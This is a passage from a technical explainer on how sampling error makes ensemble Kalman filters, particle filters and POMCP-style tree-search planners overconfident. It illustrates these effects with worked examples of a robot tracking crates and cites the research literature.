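Perturbing the readings, as in step 4, restores the missing term on average. The noise can also go on each member's predicted reading instead of the real one, a choice that van Leeuwen examines in a later paper. The alternative is a square-root filter, which uses no random noise. It moves the ensemble mean with the usual gain K but shrinks the deviations with a smaller one. For a single reading, Whitaker and Hamill's version divides K by

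1 + √(R / (P̂ + R)),

which makes the new sample variance exactly (1 − K)P̂.

For example, three ensemble members might place the crate at 8, 10 and 12 centimetres, giving a variance of 4. The camera's noise variance is also 4, and it reads 14 centimetres. The gain is therefore 0.5, so the update should move the mean from 10 to 12 and reduce the variance to 2.

| Update | New members (cm) | New variance |
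|---|---|---|
| Same reading for all | 11, 12, 13 | 1 |
| Perturbed readings 14, 16, 12 | 11, 13, 12 | 1 |
| Perturbed readings 12, 14, 16 | 10, 12, 14 | 4 |
| Square-root filter | 10.6, 12, 13.4 | 2 |

The second and third rows use the same three perturbations, −2, 0 and 2, in a different order. Their mean and variance are exactly right, but the new variance depends on which member receives which perturbation. Over the six possible orders, it ranges from 0 to 4 and is 2 only on average.

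Whitaker and Hamill measured the effect of this extra randomness in their five-member test. With perturbed readings, the stated variance differed from the correct value of 0.5 by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.14 without them. It was too small in 62 percent of cases with perturbed readings and 59 percent without. The filter with perturbed readings needed 13 members to estimate its variance as accurately as the other filter did with five. But the average stated variance was about 0.44 for both. Neither method corrects the concavity bias, because both treat the sample variance P̂ as if it were the true prior variance.

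### Chance correlations

With several crates, the robot also has to use the ensemble to estimate how their positions are related. This helps if somebody pushes a whole row of crates at once, because seeing one then tells the robot about the others. But when two quantities are unrelated, their correlation in a small sample is almost never exactly zero. For Gaussian samples, the expected squared correlation is 1/(n − 1), so with 20 members a typical chance correlation is about 0.23, positive or negative.

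The filter treats a chance correlation like a real one. If the camera reads crate A, and crate B has a sample correlation of r with it, the update reduces B's variance by the fraction

r² × P̂ / (P̂ + R),

where P̂ is the sample variance of A. The sign of r makes no difference, so chance correlations can't cancel out. Each one removes some spread from B, although the robot has learned nothing about B.

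One such loss is small, but the losses add up. Suppose the robot tracks 51 unrelated crates with 20 members. The camera reads 50 of the crates, and the last is hidden behind a pillar. All prior variances and noise variances are 1, in units of 10 centimetres as before. If the filter takes the readings one at a time, the first removes about 2.6 percent of the hidden crate's variance on average. Fifty losses of that size would leave 27 percent. Later readings remove a little less, because by then the ensemble is narrower for the other crates too. Random-matrix theory gives a better estimate. For large samples, the fraction v of the variance that remains solves

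v² + cv − 1 = 0,

where c is the number of readings divided by n − 1. Here c is 50/19, or 2.63, and v is about 0.34.

The correct variance is 1, because the readings contain no information about the hidden crate. The crate's estimated position also gets worse, since each of the 50 readings shifts it in an arbitrary direction. The mean squared error rises from 1.05 to about 1.5. The stated standard deviation falls from 10 cm to about 6 cm, while the typical error grows from 10 cm to about 12 cm. A "95 percent" safety margin based on the stated standard deviation would be too short about a third of the time.

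The variance is also too small for the crates that the camera did see. It should fall to 0.5, but it falls to about 0.25 on average. The bias was far smaller in the one-crate problem, where 20 members gave 0.487, so an engineer who tested the filter only on one crate would wrongly conclude that 20 members were enough.

The ensemble narrows more when it has fewer members or takes in more readings. With 100 members the hidden crate would keep about 78 percent of its variance, but with 20 members and 1,000 unrelated readings it would keep only 2 percent. Snyder (2025), in *Sampling error in the ensemble Kalman filter for small ensembles*, likewise concludes that in high-dimensional systems generally, a single update removes almost all of the ensemble's variance unless the observations are very uninformative. Snyder's formulas also separate the directions in which the update still improves the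 estimate from those in which sampling error outweighs the new information. The usual remedy is localization, which stops an observation from changing parts of the state judged to be unrelated to it.

### The directions an ensemble cannot represent

An ensemble of n members can vary in at most n − 1 directions around its mean, so two members vary only along a line. Suppose a robot's ensemble has two members. In one, crates A and B are at 10 and 12 centimetres, and in the other they are at 20 and 18. The ensemble represents only positions on the line through those two points. If a precise reading puts A at 15, the filter estimates that B is also at 15, with hardly any uncertainty. No reading can move the ensemble's mean off the line, because the ensemble has no variance in that direction.

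Larger ensembles have the same limit. According to Majda and Tong, a typical geophysical application has about a hundred members and a million variables, so the ensemble has zero variance in nearly all directions. The total variance can still be right on average, but only because the variance is too large in the few directions that the ensemble spans. If 20 members represent 1,000 independent variables that each have variance 1, the sample variance averages about 53 in the 19 directions that the ensemble spans and is zero in the other 981. The large variances also bring the filter's gain close to 1 in the spanned directions, so the filter follows noisy readings there almost completely.

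*The Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2017), a review written for engineers, links the filter's tendency to overconfidence mainly to ensembles with fewer members than the state has variables. It was long unclear why such ensembles work at all. Forecasters usually answer that most of the real uncertainty lies in a few directions, perhaps ten, because the dynamics damp errors in the others. Majda and Tong proved a version of this for linear models with randomly varying coefficients. They showed that the error stays in proportion to the stated uncertainty if the number of members exceeds a constant times the number of significantly uncertain directions. Their proof requires two forms of inflation, the deliberate widening of the ensemble. One offsets the concavity bias, and the other restores some variance in the missing directions.

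This answer does not necessarily apply to the robot. The atmosphere's dynamics concentrate uncertainty in a few directions, but nothing in the corridor does the same for fifty crates that different people move independently, so the uncertainty remains spread over fifty directions.

### From one update to many

A filter runs its update thousands of times, so the size of the bias in one update matters less than what happens to it afterwards. In 1999 Peter Jan van Leeuwen analysed the bias by expanding the update in powers of the sampling error. For one variable, write the sample variance as P + δ, where δ is the error. The updated variance is then approximately

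PR/(P + R) + R²δ/(P + R)² − R²δ²/(P + R)³.

The first term is the exact answer. The second averages to zero, because δ is as often positive as negative in the sense that its mean is zero. The third is always negative, and since δ² averages 2P²/(n − 1) for Gaussian samples, the expected loss is about

2P²R² / [(n − 1)(P + R)³].

The expansion also explains what happens when an ensemble's gain doesn't come from its own members. Houtekamer and Mitchell called the problem "inbreeding" and proposed a double ensemble in 1998, in which the filter keeps two ensembles and updates each with the gain from the other. An ensemble that is too wide by chance then no longer receives an especially large gain. But the gain from the other ensemble is still wrong, and for an independent ensemble any wrong gain leaves more variance than the best one. To leading order, the average excess equals the loss in the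 formula above. Van Leeuwen predicted that the double ensemble would reverse the sign of the bias in the first update, and Whitaker and Hamill confirmed it in their test.

With two ensembles of five members and P = R = 1, the stated variance averages 0.56, above the exact 0.5. The mean of all ten members has a mean squared error of 0.57, so the stated variance nearly matches the filter's actual squared error. This result holds only for the first update, because afterwards the ensembles have influenced each other and are no longer independent. The double ensemble also needs twice the members, and in Whitaker and Hamill's test its individual variance estimates were no more accurate than those of a single ensemble of half the total size.

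In an ordinary ensemble, the bias levels off because a narrower ensemble has a smaller gain, and a smaller gain removes less variance at the next update. Raanes, Bocquet and Carrassi (2019), in *Adaptive covariance inflation in the ensemble Kalman filter by Gaussian scale mixtures*, call it a misconception that the losses accumulate until no spread is left. Their example is a model that multiplies the state by √2 in each cycle, with an observation noise variance of 2. The exact variance is 2 before each update and 1 after it. Suppose a filter draws 20 fresh members from its own stated distribution in every cycle. By the expansion, its variance before the update averages about 1.95 after one cycle and settles near 1.86. The bias grows almost threefold and then stays at 7 percent.

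Del Moral and colleagues proved this in general for linear models with Gaussian noise and perturbed readings. The expected sample covariance before the update is never larger than the exact one. If the ensemble has somewhat more members than the state has variables, the gap stays below a constant divided by the ensemble size, however long the filter runs. *A theoretical analysis of one-dimensional discrete generation ensemble Kalman particle filters* (2021) had proved the same for one variable and shown that the gain is also too small.

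Square-root filters do even better on linear problems. Once the first ensemble is drawn, they add no further sampling error, and the sample covariance follows the same recursion as the exact covariance. The analysis in *Time-uniform accuracy of ensemble Kalman filters with localization* (2026) relies on this property. Because the effect of the starting covariance gradually fades, an ensemble that began too narrow recovers. Raanes and colleagues observed this recovery with 40 members. When they replaced the linear model with a nonlinear one that has the same exact solution, the sampling errors persisted, and the variances averaged 1.95 and 0.98 instead of 2 and 1.

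### Filter divergence

An ensemble that is too narrow can lead to filter divergence, in which the actual error becomes far larger than the ensemble's spread and new observations no longer correct it. In the same linear example, the model multiplies the error of the mean by √2 in each cycle, and the update multiplies it by 1 − K, where K is the gain. With the correct gain of 0.5, the product of these two factors is 0.71, so old errors shrink. If the variance before the update is below 0.83, the gain falls below 0.29, the product exceeds 1, and old errors grow.

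In the linear model this phase is brief, because the model widens the ensemble by the same factor of √2. An ensemble whose variance has dropped to 0.5 is back above 0.83 after two cycles. Raanes and colleagues argue that this recovery is not guaranteed in a nonlinear, chaotic model. A narrow ensemble may grow less than the real error, which makes it even narrower relative to that error and reduces its growth again. They describe this argument as heuristic, so it explains how a small bias could keep growing but does not prove that it must.

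*Reconstructing Rayleigh–Bénard flows from temperature-only measurements using the Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2026) uses only temperature readings to estimate the motion of a fluid heated from below. As the ensemble collapsed, the gain shrank and the filter gave too much weight to its forecast, so inflation was necessary.

Missing directions lead to divergence more directly, because the update never corrects errors that grow in a direction where the ensemble has no variance. In *Noise-scaled accuracy of the ensemble Kalman filter*, Takeda and Miyoshi (2026) looked for the smallest ensemble that avoids this in the Lorenz 96 model, a ring of 40 variables that imitates some features of the atmosphere. Their experiments suggest that the ensemble needs one more member than the number of directions in which small errors grow. Earlier work also counted neutral directions, in which errors neither grow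 nor shrink, so its minimum was at least one member higher. Takeda and Miyoshi's lower figure applies when observations are very accurate and the ensemble starts out well aligned with the growing directions. If the ensemble has fewer members than the minimum, widening it does not help, because multiplying a variance of zero leaves it at zero.

An error in the estimated position of a stationary crate does not grow between readings, so sampling error alone will not make the robot's filter diverge in this way, but model error can. Suppose the model assumes that crates never move, and the robot has taken 49 readings of one crate, starting from P = R = 1. The filter's variance is then 1/50, a standard deviation of 1.4 centimetres, and the gain for the next reading is about 0.02. If somebody pushes the crate 20 centimetres, the next reading moves the estimate by only 0.4 centimetres on average.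 The robot would need 50 more readings to make up half the distance, and so would an exact filter with the same model.

### Does nonlinearity make the bias worse?

*CAR-EnKF* (Jiang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) argues that no general result shows that nonlinear dynamics reduce an ensemble's spread, though textbook explanations often list them among the causes. If the members and the model's noise are independent draws from the correct distributions, and the filter only predicts, without updating, then the expected sample covariance equals the true covariance however nonlinear the model is. This is compatible with the experiment by Raanes and colleagues, in which the nonlinear model kept producing new sampling error in both directions and the concave update turned that error into a loss of spread.

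The forecast step can still lose variance because of errors in carrying covariances forward. *Inaccuracy of Ensemble-Based Covariance Propagation, Beyond Sampling Error* reports these errors even in large ensembles. They also distort the correlations between neighbouring points. Localization does not remove these errors, although it can reduce the false correlations between distant points, which appeared with 200 ensemble members but not with 4,000.

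Nonlinear measurements, such as the distances and angles robots constantly rely on, can make the filter understate its variance. The filter chooses its gain from how the predicted readings vary around the forecast, but the update then moves the mean to a place where the sensor may respond differently. Suppose the reading changes by 6 units for every unit of distance near the forecast, but by only 2 near the updated mean. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, the gain is 0.15 and the standard formula gives an updated variance of 0.1. With the sensor's response at the new location, the same gain leaves a variance of (1 − 0.15 × 2)² + 0.15² × 4, or 0.58. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem from their earlier work, proved under certain approximations, that such updates understate the variance on average.

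Their test problem resembles the corridor more than any weather model does. A simulated robot drives in a circle and uses distances and bearings to estimate its own pose and the positions of 150 landmarks. These readings are nonlinear in the state. The state has 303 variables and the ensemble only 100 members, so the filter also has to handle chance correlations and at least 204 directions in which the ensemble has no spread.

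Ensemble filters can also leave the ensemble too wide. *Controlling overestimation of error covariance in ensemble Kalman filters with sparse observations* (2011) deals with systems in which observations are so sparse that the filter overestimates its error covariance. The proofs that the variance is too small on average assume linear models, Gaussian noise and correctly specified sensors. A robot with few readings and a poor model may violate all three assumptions.

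## Why do particle filters collapse in high dimensions?

The ensemble Kalman filter describes a belief by its mean and covariances, which suits a belief with a single peak. A robot's belief often has two peaks. For example, the crate may be flush with the wall or stick out by 30 centimetres, while positions in between are unlikely. A particle filter can represent such a belief, but its update only reweights existing particles and never moves them. When many independent readings arrive together, usually no particle fits them all, and the one that fits best gets almost all the weight.

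### The bootstrap particle filter

The simplest version is the bootstrap filter, which Gordon, Salmond and Smith published in 1993. It starts each cycle with N equally weighted particles and has three steps:

1. Propagate: run each particle through the transition model, with its own random draw of any noise in the model.
2. Weight: compute the likelihood of each particle, which is the probability of the new observation if that particle were the true state. Divide by the sum of the likelihoods, so that the weights add up to 1.
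3. Resample: draw N particles from the current ones with replacement, each with a probability equal to its weight. Then set all weights back to 1/N.

Suppose five particles place a crate at 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 centimetres, and the camera reads 14 with a noise standard deviation of 2. The weights are about 0.00, 0.01, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. Resampling might return one particle at 10, two at 12 and two at 16.

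The effective sample size measures how many particles still count. It is the number of independent draws from the correct belief that would give the same accuracy, and the usual approximation is

N_eff = 1 / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of particle i. It equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. In the example it is about 2.5.

Resampling makes the current belief slightly worse, because it replaces each particle's exact weight with a random number of copies. As Fearnhead and Künsch explain, it helps in later cycles because the copies of a good particle can explore different futures, while the filter stops using computation on bad ones. Without resampling, a few particles hold nearly all the weight after a few cycles.

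The bootstrap particle filter gives the exact belief with infinitely many particles, even when the model is nonlinear and the noise is not Gaussian. The ensemble Kalman filter has no such guarantee. At any fixed time, the particle filter's error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of particles. But this rate alone does not determine how large N must be before the error is small, and for some problems no computer could hold enough particles.

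### How one particle takes all the weight

Let the robot track d unrelated crates, with one reading of each. A particle is now a list of d positions. As before, distances are in units of 10 centimetres, and the prior variance P and the noise variance R are both 1. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a particle's weight is

−½ Σ (yⱼ − xⱼ)², with the sum running over the d crates,

where yⱼ is the reading of crate j and xⱼ is the particle's position for it. Each crate adds a separate random term, so the variance of the log weight across particles, written τ², grows in proportion to the number of crates. With P = R = 1, each crate adds 2.5 on average.

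The weight is the exponential of this sum, so moderate differences in fit produce very large ratios between weights. With 10 crates, τ is 5, and a particle that fits one standard deviation better than another has about 150 times its weight. With 160 crates, τ is 20, and the ratio is nearly 500 million.

Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, showed that the sum is close to Gaussian when d is large. The N log weights then behave like N draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation τ. Such draws are sparse near the top. Just below the largest, there are only about √(2 log N)/τ particles per unit of log weight, where log is the natural logarithm. A particle that lies g units below the largest has e^(−g) times its weight. Adding up these contributions gives √(2 log N)/τ as the expected total weight of all the other particles, relative to the largest.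 This leads to the relation that Snyder, in *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems*, gives for the largest weight:

E(1 / largest weight) ≈ 1 + √(2 log N)/τ.

With 1,000 particles and 160 crates, τ² is 160 × 2.5 = 400, so τ is 20, and √(2 log 1,000) is about 3.7. The right side is therefore 1.19, which corresponds to a largest weight near 0.84 and leaves about 0.16 for the other 999 particles combined.

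Snyder also simulated single updates of a linear system of this kind, using 1,000 particles and repeating each update 1,000 times. The largest weight was close to 1 more often as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 40 to 160. At 160 dimensions, it fell in the histogram's top bin in more than 400 of the 1,000 runs.

The relation holds only near collapse, when √(log N)/τ is much smaller than 1. This ratio is 0.13 in the worked case, but it would be 0.53 with 10 crates, too large for the formula to be reliable. The log weights must also be roughly Gaussian. According to Snyder (2017), this happens in well-observed systems with many independent and comparably important degrees of freedom.

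Slivinski and Snyder tested the relation in *Exploring Practical Estimates of the Ensemble Size Necessary for Particle Filters*, using a 100-variable version of the nonlinear Lorenz 96 model. The relation predicted the largest weight well near collapse and less well further from it. They estimated τ² from the members of a working ensemble Kalman filter, so an engineer can check whether a particle filter is feasible before building one. The ensemble has to be large, because estimates of τ² from a small one tend to be too high.

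### How many particles would be enough?

To keep the largest weight constant when τ² doubles, log N must also double, which means squaring the number of particles. If 1,000 particles give a largest weight of 0.84 with 160 crates, the robot needs a million particles with 320 crates and a trillion with 640 just to keep the largest weight at 0.84.

Increasing the number of particles at a slower rate does not prevent collapse. Bengtsson and colleagues used d^2.5 particles in d dimensions, from 316 in 10 dimensions to 100,000 in 100 dimensions, and the largest weight still moved towards 1. The weights also collapsed, though more slowly, when they replaced the Gaussian sensor noise with heavy-tailed noise, which penalizes large misfits less.

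The best-known estimate comes from simulations in *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (Snyder et al., 2008), which indicated that a state of 200 independent variables, each observed separately, requires at least 10¹¹ particles. Storing that many particles would take about 160 terabytes at eight bytes per number.

The figure comes from simulating one problem with one criterion of success, not from the asymptotic formula. Snyder's relation implies that N must grow like exp(τ²/2). With unit variances, 200 dimensions give τ² = 500, so the filter would need more than 10¹⁰⁸ particles if exp(τ²/2) were a literal count. The expression describes how fast the requirement grows with τ², but the actual number also depends on a constant factor and on how accurate the belief has to be.

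Surace, Kutschireiter and Pfister (2017), in *How to avoid the curse of dimensionality*, found that far fewer particles, 6,434, were enough for a different 200-dimensional problem, in which the state drifts randomly and readings arrive continuously. But they required only a mean squared error of at most 1, which a filter could achieve by ignoring every reading and always guessing the long-run average. The number of particles needed still grew exponentially, by a factor of about 1.3 for every 10 added dimensions, or about 1.5 when the error had to be at most 0.85. Extrapolating the slower-growing curve to 1,000 dimensions gives about seven trillion particles.

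### Why collapse is overconfidence

A belief with all its weight on one particle has no spread, so it represents no uncertainty. With 160 crates the collapse is not quite complete, but the belief is already much too narrow. The weighted variance is roughly (1 − Σ wᵢ²) times the variance of the particles' positions. With a largest weight of 0.84, Σ wᵢ² is at least 0.71, so the belief's variance for each crate is below 0.3, whereas exact inference would give 0.5.

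The error is much larger than 0.5 because even the best particle is closer to a random guess than to the truth. Averaged over the crates, the squared distance between a typical particle's positions and the readings is 3. For the best of 1,000 particles it is about 2.2, and for the true positions it would be 1. A Gaussian approximation gives the following errors for each crate.

| Belief about 160 crates | Stated variance | Mean squared error |
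|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prior belief, ignoring the camera | 1 | 1 |
| Best of 1,000 particles, alone | 0 | about 1.6 |
| One particle picked at random | 0 | 2 |

A robot with a collapsed filter would locate the crates less accurately than a robot with its camera switched off, while treating its estimate as certain.

Surace and colleagues observed this in simulations with 10,000 particles and no resampling. The exact filter would have had a mean squared error of 0.5. As the effective sample size fell towards 1, the particle filter's error rose to 2, the same as for a random guess. In up to 50 dimensions the estimate improved briefly before it got worse, while in much higher dimensions it got worse from the start.

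Resampling hides this collapse. In the 160-crate case, it would turn the leading particle into about 840 identical copies and give every particle a weight of 1/1,000. The formula for the effective sample size would then return 1,000, although the filter would hold only a few distinct states. Surace and colleagues warn that the formula is misleading here because it uses the particles' weights but not their positions. Calculating it before resampling, or counting the distinct particles afterwards, would reveal the collapse.

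Resampling also cannot recover the states that the filter has discarded. New variety comes only from random motion in the propagate step, and that takes time. Surace and colleagues found that the time the copies need to spread out settles at a constant as the number of dimensions d grows, while the time until the weights collapse again shrinks in proportion to 1/d. In high dimensions the weights therefore collapse again before the copies have moved far enough apart to help. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017) likewise finds that resampling is quite often not enough to prevent collapse.

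The problem is worse for crates that stand still. If the transition model contains no randomness, identical copies stay identical. Even chaos, which restores the spread of weather ensembles, can't separate them, because two copies that start from exactly the same state follow exactly the same path. Once all particles are copies of one state, every new reading gives them equal weights, however badly it fits. Observations then have no effect on the belief, which is an extreme form of filter divergence. Adding a little random noise to the copies separates them but also changes the belief.

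Fearnhead and Künsch point out that when part of the state never changes, the number of particles needed for a given accuracy often grows exponentially with the number of time steps. A filter that works for one round of readings may therefore fail after a hundred, even if the robot never sees more than a few crates.

### Better sensors make collapse worse

The number of variables in the state does not appear in Snyder's relation. What counts is τ², which depends on how much the readings discriminate between particles. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Slivinski and Snyder give its expected value as

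τ² = Σ rⱼ (1 + 1.5 rⱼ).

If the crates' positions are independent and each crate has one reading, rⱼ is the prior variance of crate j's position divided by the variance of the camera's noise. In general, the r's are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the predicted readings, measured in units of the sensor noise. The table below assumes that the robot's prior for each position has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres.

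| What the robot observes | Noise standard deviation | τ² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 1,000 crates | 10 cm | 12.5 |
| 10 of 10 crates | 10 cm | 25 |
| 10 of 10 crates, with two cameras | 10 cm each | 80 |
| 10 of 10 crates | 5 cm | 280 |
| 160 of 160 crates | 10 cm | 400 |

A robot with 1,000 crates in its state can have a smaller τ² than a robot with 10. With 10 crates, halving the standard deviation of the camera's noise raises τ² by about as much as observing 100 more crates would. A better camera always reduces the expected error of exact inference, but it can increase the error of a particle filter with a fixed number of particles, because fewer of the particles remain compatible with the readings.

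An experiment with simulated ocean drifters, which are buoys that float with the current, shows this. Holm, Sætra and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Massively Parallel Implicit Equal-Weights Particle Filter for Ocean Drift Trajectory Forecasting*, modelled an area the size of the Barents Sea on a grid of 500 by 300 cells with three variables per cell, so the state had 450,000 numbers. To make the test fair to the standard particle filter, they first used a more advanced filter to bring 100 particles close to the true currents. They then calculated the weights that the standard filter would assign to those particles with different numbers of drifters.

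With one drifter, which supplies two numbers, about nine particles had a weight above 1 percent. With two drifters, only two particles did. When Holm and colleagues repeated the calculation with ten times the observation noise variance, more particles kept some weight, but with six or more drifters, most of the weight was still on three particles. The state was the same size in every run, so the differences came from the number and precision of the observations.

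Weather forecasting has a far larger τ². *What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us* (2015) notes that forecasting systems typically take in millions of observations, so τ² is large even if each observation distinguishes only moderately between particles. A filter can reduce τ² by using the new observations when it propagates the particles, as the "optimal" proposal does, or by letting each observation reweight only the nearby part of the state, as local particle filters do.

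A particle filter can avoid collapse even when τ² is large. Suppose the robot tracks a single crate with a camera whose noise is 1 centimetre. Then r is 100 and τ² is about 15,000, but 1,000 particles still give an effective sample size of about 100, because roughly one particle in ten is close enough to the reading to get significant weight. Snyder's relation does not apply here, because the sum has only one term and the log weights are far from Gaussian. With ten crates and the same camera, only about one particle in ten billion would be close enough to all ten readings, so the filter would collapse.

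### Which agents are safe?

*Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (Bickel, Li and Bengtsson, 2008) defines an effective dimension as the sum of the r's. It shows that the weights do not collapse if this sum stays bounded as the number of variables grows. If the sum grows slowly, collapse is slow too. Suppose r is 1 for the first crate, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. With 1,000 crates, τ² is only about 10, compared with 2,500 if every r were 1.

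Particle filters therefore avoid collapse in many ordinary robot problems. A robot that updates its own position and heading estimates three numbers. If the new reading of each is about as uncertain as the prediction, τ² is 7.5 and 1,000 particles give an effective sample size of about 300. Tracking one moving target, which Fearnhead and Künsch mention as the problem that first motivated particle filters, is similar because the state is just a position and a velocity. In both cases the state also moves with some randomness, so copies of a particle separate again after resampling. A filter that tracks many objects also avoids collapse if it receives only a few vague readings at a time and the objects move unpredictably between readings.

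Particle filters can collapse even in low dimensions if the agent starts out knowing very little. Suppose a robot starts at an unknown place in a hall 50 metres square, and its sensors can locate it to within 10 centimetres. The hall contains 250,000 squares 10 centimetres wide. With 1,000 particles scattered at random, the chance that any of them lands in the right square is about 0.4 percent. The robot needs several hundred thousand particles at the start, but a few hundred may be enough once it knows roughly where it is.

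The bootstrap filter is least suitable for an agent that must estimate many independent quantities at once from precise readings, such as the simulated robot in the previous section, which located 150 landmarks from distances and bearings. If each particle contained a complete map, a particle would keep its weight only if its map were right about all the visible landmarks.

Planning agents often store far fewer than 1,000 particles, so they reach this limit earlier. With P = R = 1, a robot that represents its belief with 20 particles has an effective sample size of about 13 after one reading of one crate, and about three after one reading of each of five crates.

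## How does tree search make a planner expect to know more than it will?

To choose an action, an agent has to predict what it will know after each action it might take, and it uses samples for this as well as for its current belief. A planner that searches a tree of possible futures therefore keeps a separate small set of samples at every node, and the beliefs these represent can be far narrower than the agent's current one. In some searches, each belief shrinks to a single state, and the planner chooses as though the next observation would reveal the true state.

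### How the search works

In online planning, the agent searches only from its current belief, takes one action, updates its belief with the real observation and then searches again. The planner POMCP builds its tree by running thousands of simulations. Each simulation has five steps:

1. Draw a state from the current belief.
2. Choose the action a with the highest value of Q(a) + c√(log N / N(a)). Q(a) is the average reward that earlier simulations collected after taking a at this node, N counts visits to the node, and N(a) counts how often the planner has tried a there. The constant c controls how much it explores.
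3. Run the simulator once to get a next state, a reward and an observation.
4. Move to the child node for that action and observation, add the new state to the node's particles, and go back to step 2.
5. On reaching a new node, estimate the remaining reward with a simple default policy, and update the averages along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root.

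A node's particles are the states of all the simulations that reached it. Suppose the robot in the corridor can pass close, pass wide or take another look, and its camera returns one of ten readings. If 1,000 simulations spread evenly over the tree, a node one step down holds about 33 particles, and a node two steps down holds about one. In practice the planner sends more simulations down promising branches, so the nodes there hold more particles.

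### Why every node can end up with one particle

Most cameras and range sensors return a number from a continuous range, so two simulated readings almost never coincide. Every simulation therefore creates a new child node, and the tree never grows beyond its first layer. Double progressive widening prevents this by limiting a node to about kN^α children after N visits, where k and α are constants. With k = 5 and α = 1/15, a thousand visits produce about eight observations. Once a node reaches its limit, the planner reuses an existing observation and continues from a state stored at that observation's child node.

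The tree can now grow deep, but each child still stores only one state. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, prove what such a search converges to. If the observation density is finite everywhere, each call to the simulator returns a new observation with probability one, so no second simulated state joins a node's particles. Every later simulation that passes through the node continues from the same state, so within the tree the observation that labels the node identifies that state exactly.

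Below the root, the planner is therefore solving a problem in which it can see the state. The proof describes this as an ordinary decision process with one extra state, which stands for the current belief. The first action starts from that extra state, and everything after it happens in full view. An earlier theorem guarantees that the search finds the optimal values of this process, which are the QMDP values of the original problem:

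Q_MDP(b, a) = Σ b(s) Q_MDP(s, a), with the sum running over all states s.

Here Q_MDP(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally with the state always visible. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced this approximation in 1995 as a way to choose actions with little computation. The search produces the same approximation, though it isn't designed to.

After n simulations, the search's estimate differs from the QMDP value by at most a constant divided by n^(1/(10D − 7)), where D is the depth of the search, with a probability that quickly approaches 1. For a depth of 10 the exponent is 1/93, so halving this bound would take about 10²⁸ times as many simulations. The theorem therefore identifies the limit but gives little indication of how fast the search approaches it. It applies to a modified search with a different exploration rule and no default policy,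 but the single-particle result also holds for the unmodified version. Sunberg and Kochenderfer expect similar behaviour from the planners DESPOT and ABT, which also put states in the same node only if they produced the same observation.

This error remains however many simulations the planner runs, so it is not sampling error as defined earlier. It also differs from weight collapse in a particle filter, since these particles have no weights. A perfect belief at the root would not prevent it.

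### An agent that waits for ever

An agent faces two doors. One hides a reward of 10 and the other a penalty of 100. Both arrangements are equally likely, and opening a door ends the problem. The agent can also listen, with a penalty of 1, or wait, with no penalty. Both actions return a continuous microphone reading, but only the reading from listening carries information about the doors. The discount factor is 0.95.

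In the collapsed search, the agent knows where the prize is after any action that leaves the doors shut, and then collects 10. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and listening is worth 1 less. Opening a door now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45.

| First action | Value in the collapsed search | Value with realistic listening |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 9.5 | 3.6 |
| Listen | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Open either door | −45 | −45 |

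The right-hand column assumes that the agent uses only the direction of each reading, which is correct 85 percent of the time. The agent's best plan is then to listen until one door leads by three reports and open that door.

The collapsed search chooses to wait. Since waiting leaves the real belief at 50–50, the agent repeats the same calculation at the next step and waits again. It never collects anything, although it always expects 9.5. A perfect microphone would not help. It would make the search's value of 8.5 for listening exactly right, but the search would still value waiting at 9.5 because it treats noise as though it revealed the prize. The correct value of waiting is 0.95 × 8.5, or about 8.1.

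The same agent does well if it cannot wait. Listening, which it values at 8.5, is then its best way to put off the decision, so it listens until it values opening a door at more than 8.5. That happens when one door leads by three reports, which is also when the best plan opens a door. The agent gathers information only because its best way to delay happens to be informative.

### Repairing the search with weights

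Sunberg and Kochenderfer fix the search by letting one observation node hold many states, each weighted by the probability density of the node's observation given that state. POMCPOW, one of their two algorithms, simulates one state at a time, as POMCP does. Whenever a simulation reuses an observation, the planner adds the new state and its weight to that node, then samples a state from the node in proportion to the weights and continues from there. Each node's belief therefore gains states as the planner revisits it, and the most explored branches have the most states.

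PFT-DPW searches over whole beliefs. Each new node gets its particles from a complete particle filter update with a simulated observation. The number of particles is the same throughout the tree, so it has to be large enough to include the important states and small enough for the planner to build a useful tree in time. In tests, 20 particles were enough.

The weights let the planner distinguish waiting from listening. The noise after a wait is equally probable wherever the prize is, so all particles keep equal weights and the node's belief stays at 50–50. If a simulated listen returns a reading that is four times as probable with the prize on the left, a node with equal numbers of left and right particles gives the left door a probability of 0.8. Opening that door would have an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the planner can work out that it should listen again.

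The fix requires a formula for the observation density, whereas POMCP needs only a simulator. Sunberg and Kochenderfer reply that ordinary particle filters need the same formula and that an approximate one may be enough.

The experiments compared planners on five problems, allowing one second of computation per step. An independent particle filter tracked the actual belief, so the differences come from the planning. In Light Dark, the agent moves along a line and earns 100 for declaring that it is at the origin, but loses 100 for declaring this anywhere else. Its position readings are precise only near position 10, so it has to detour there to locate itself. In Sub Hunt, a submarine can locate its target at any distance with active sonar, but this alerts the target and cuts the chance of a hit to 60 percent. In Van der Pol Tag, an accurate reading of a moving target carries a penalty of 5.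 Multilane is a driving problem in which the agent learns about other drivers by watching them, without a penalty. Laser Tag has discrete observations.

| Planner | Light Dark | Sub Hunt | Van der Pol Tag | Multilane | Laser Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 69.2 | 29.3 | 30.9 | −10.3 |
| PFT-DPW | 57.2 | 77.4 | 27.2 | 21.4 | −11.1 |
| POMCP with widening | −7.3 | 28.3 | 16.4 | 29.6 | −10.6 |
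| DESPOT | −6.8 | 26.8 | – | 36.0 | −8.9 |
| QMDP | −6.4 | 28.0 | – | – | −10.5 |
| POMCP with rounded observations | 61.1 | 28.0 | 14.7 | – | −14.1 |

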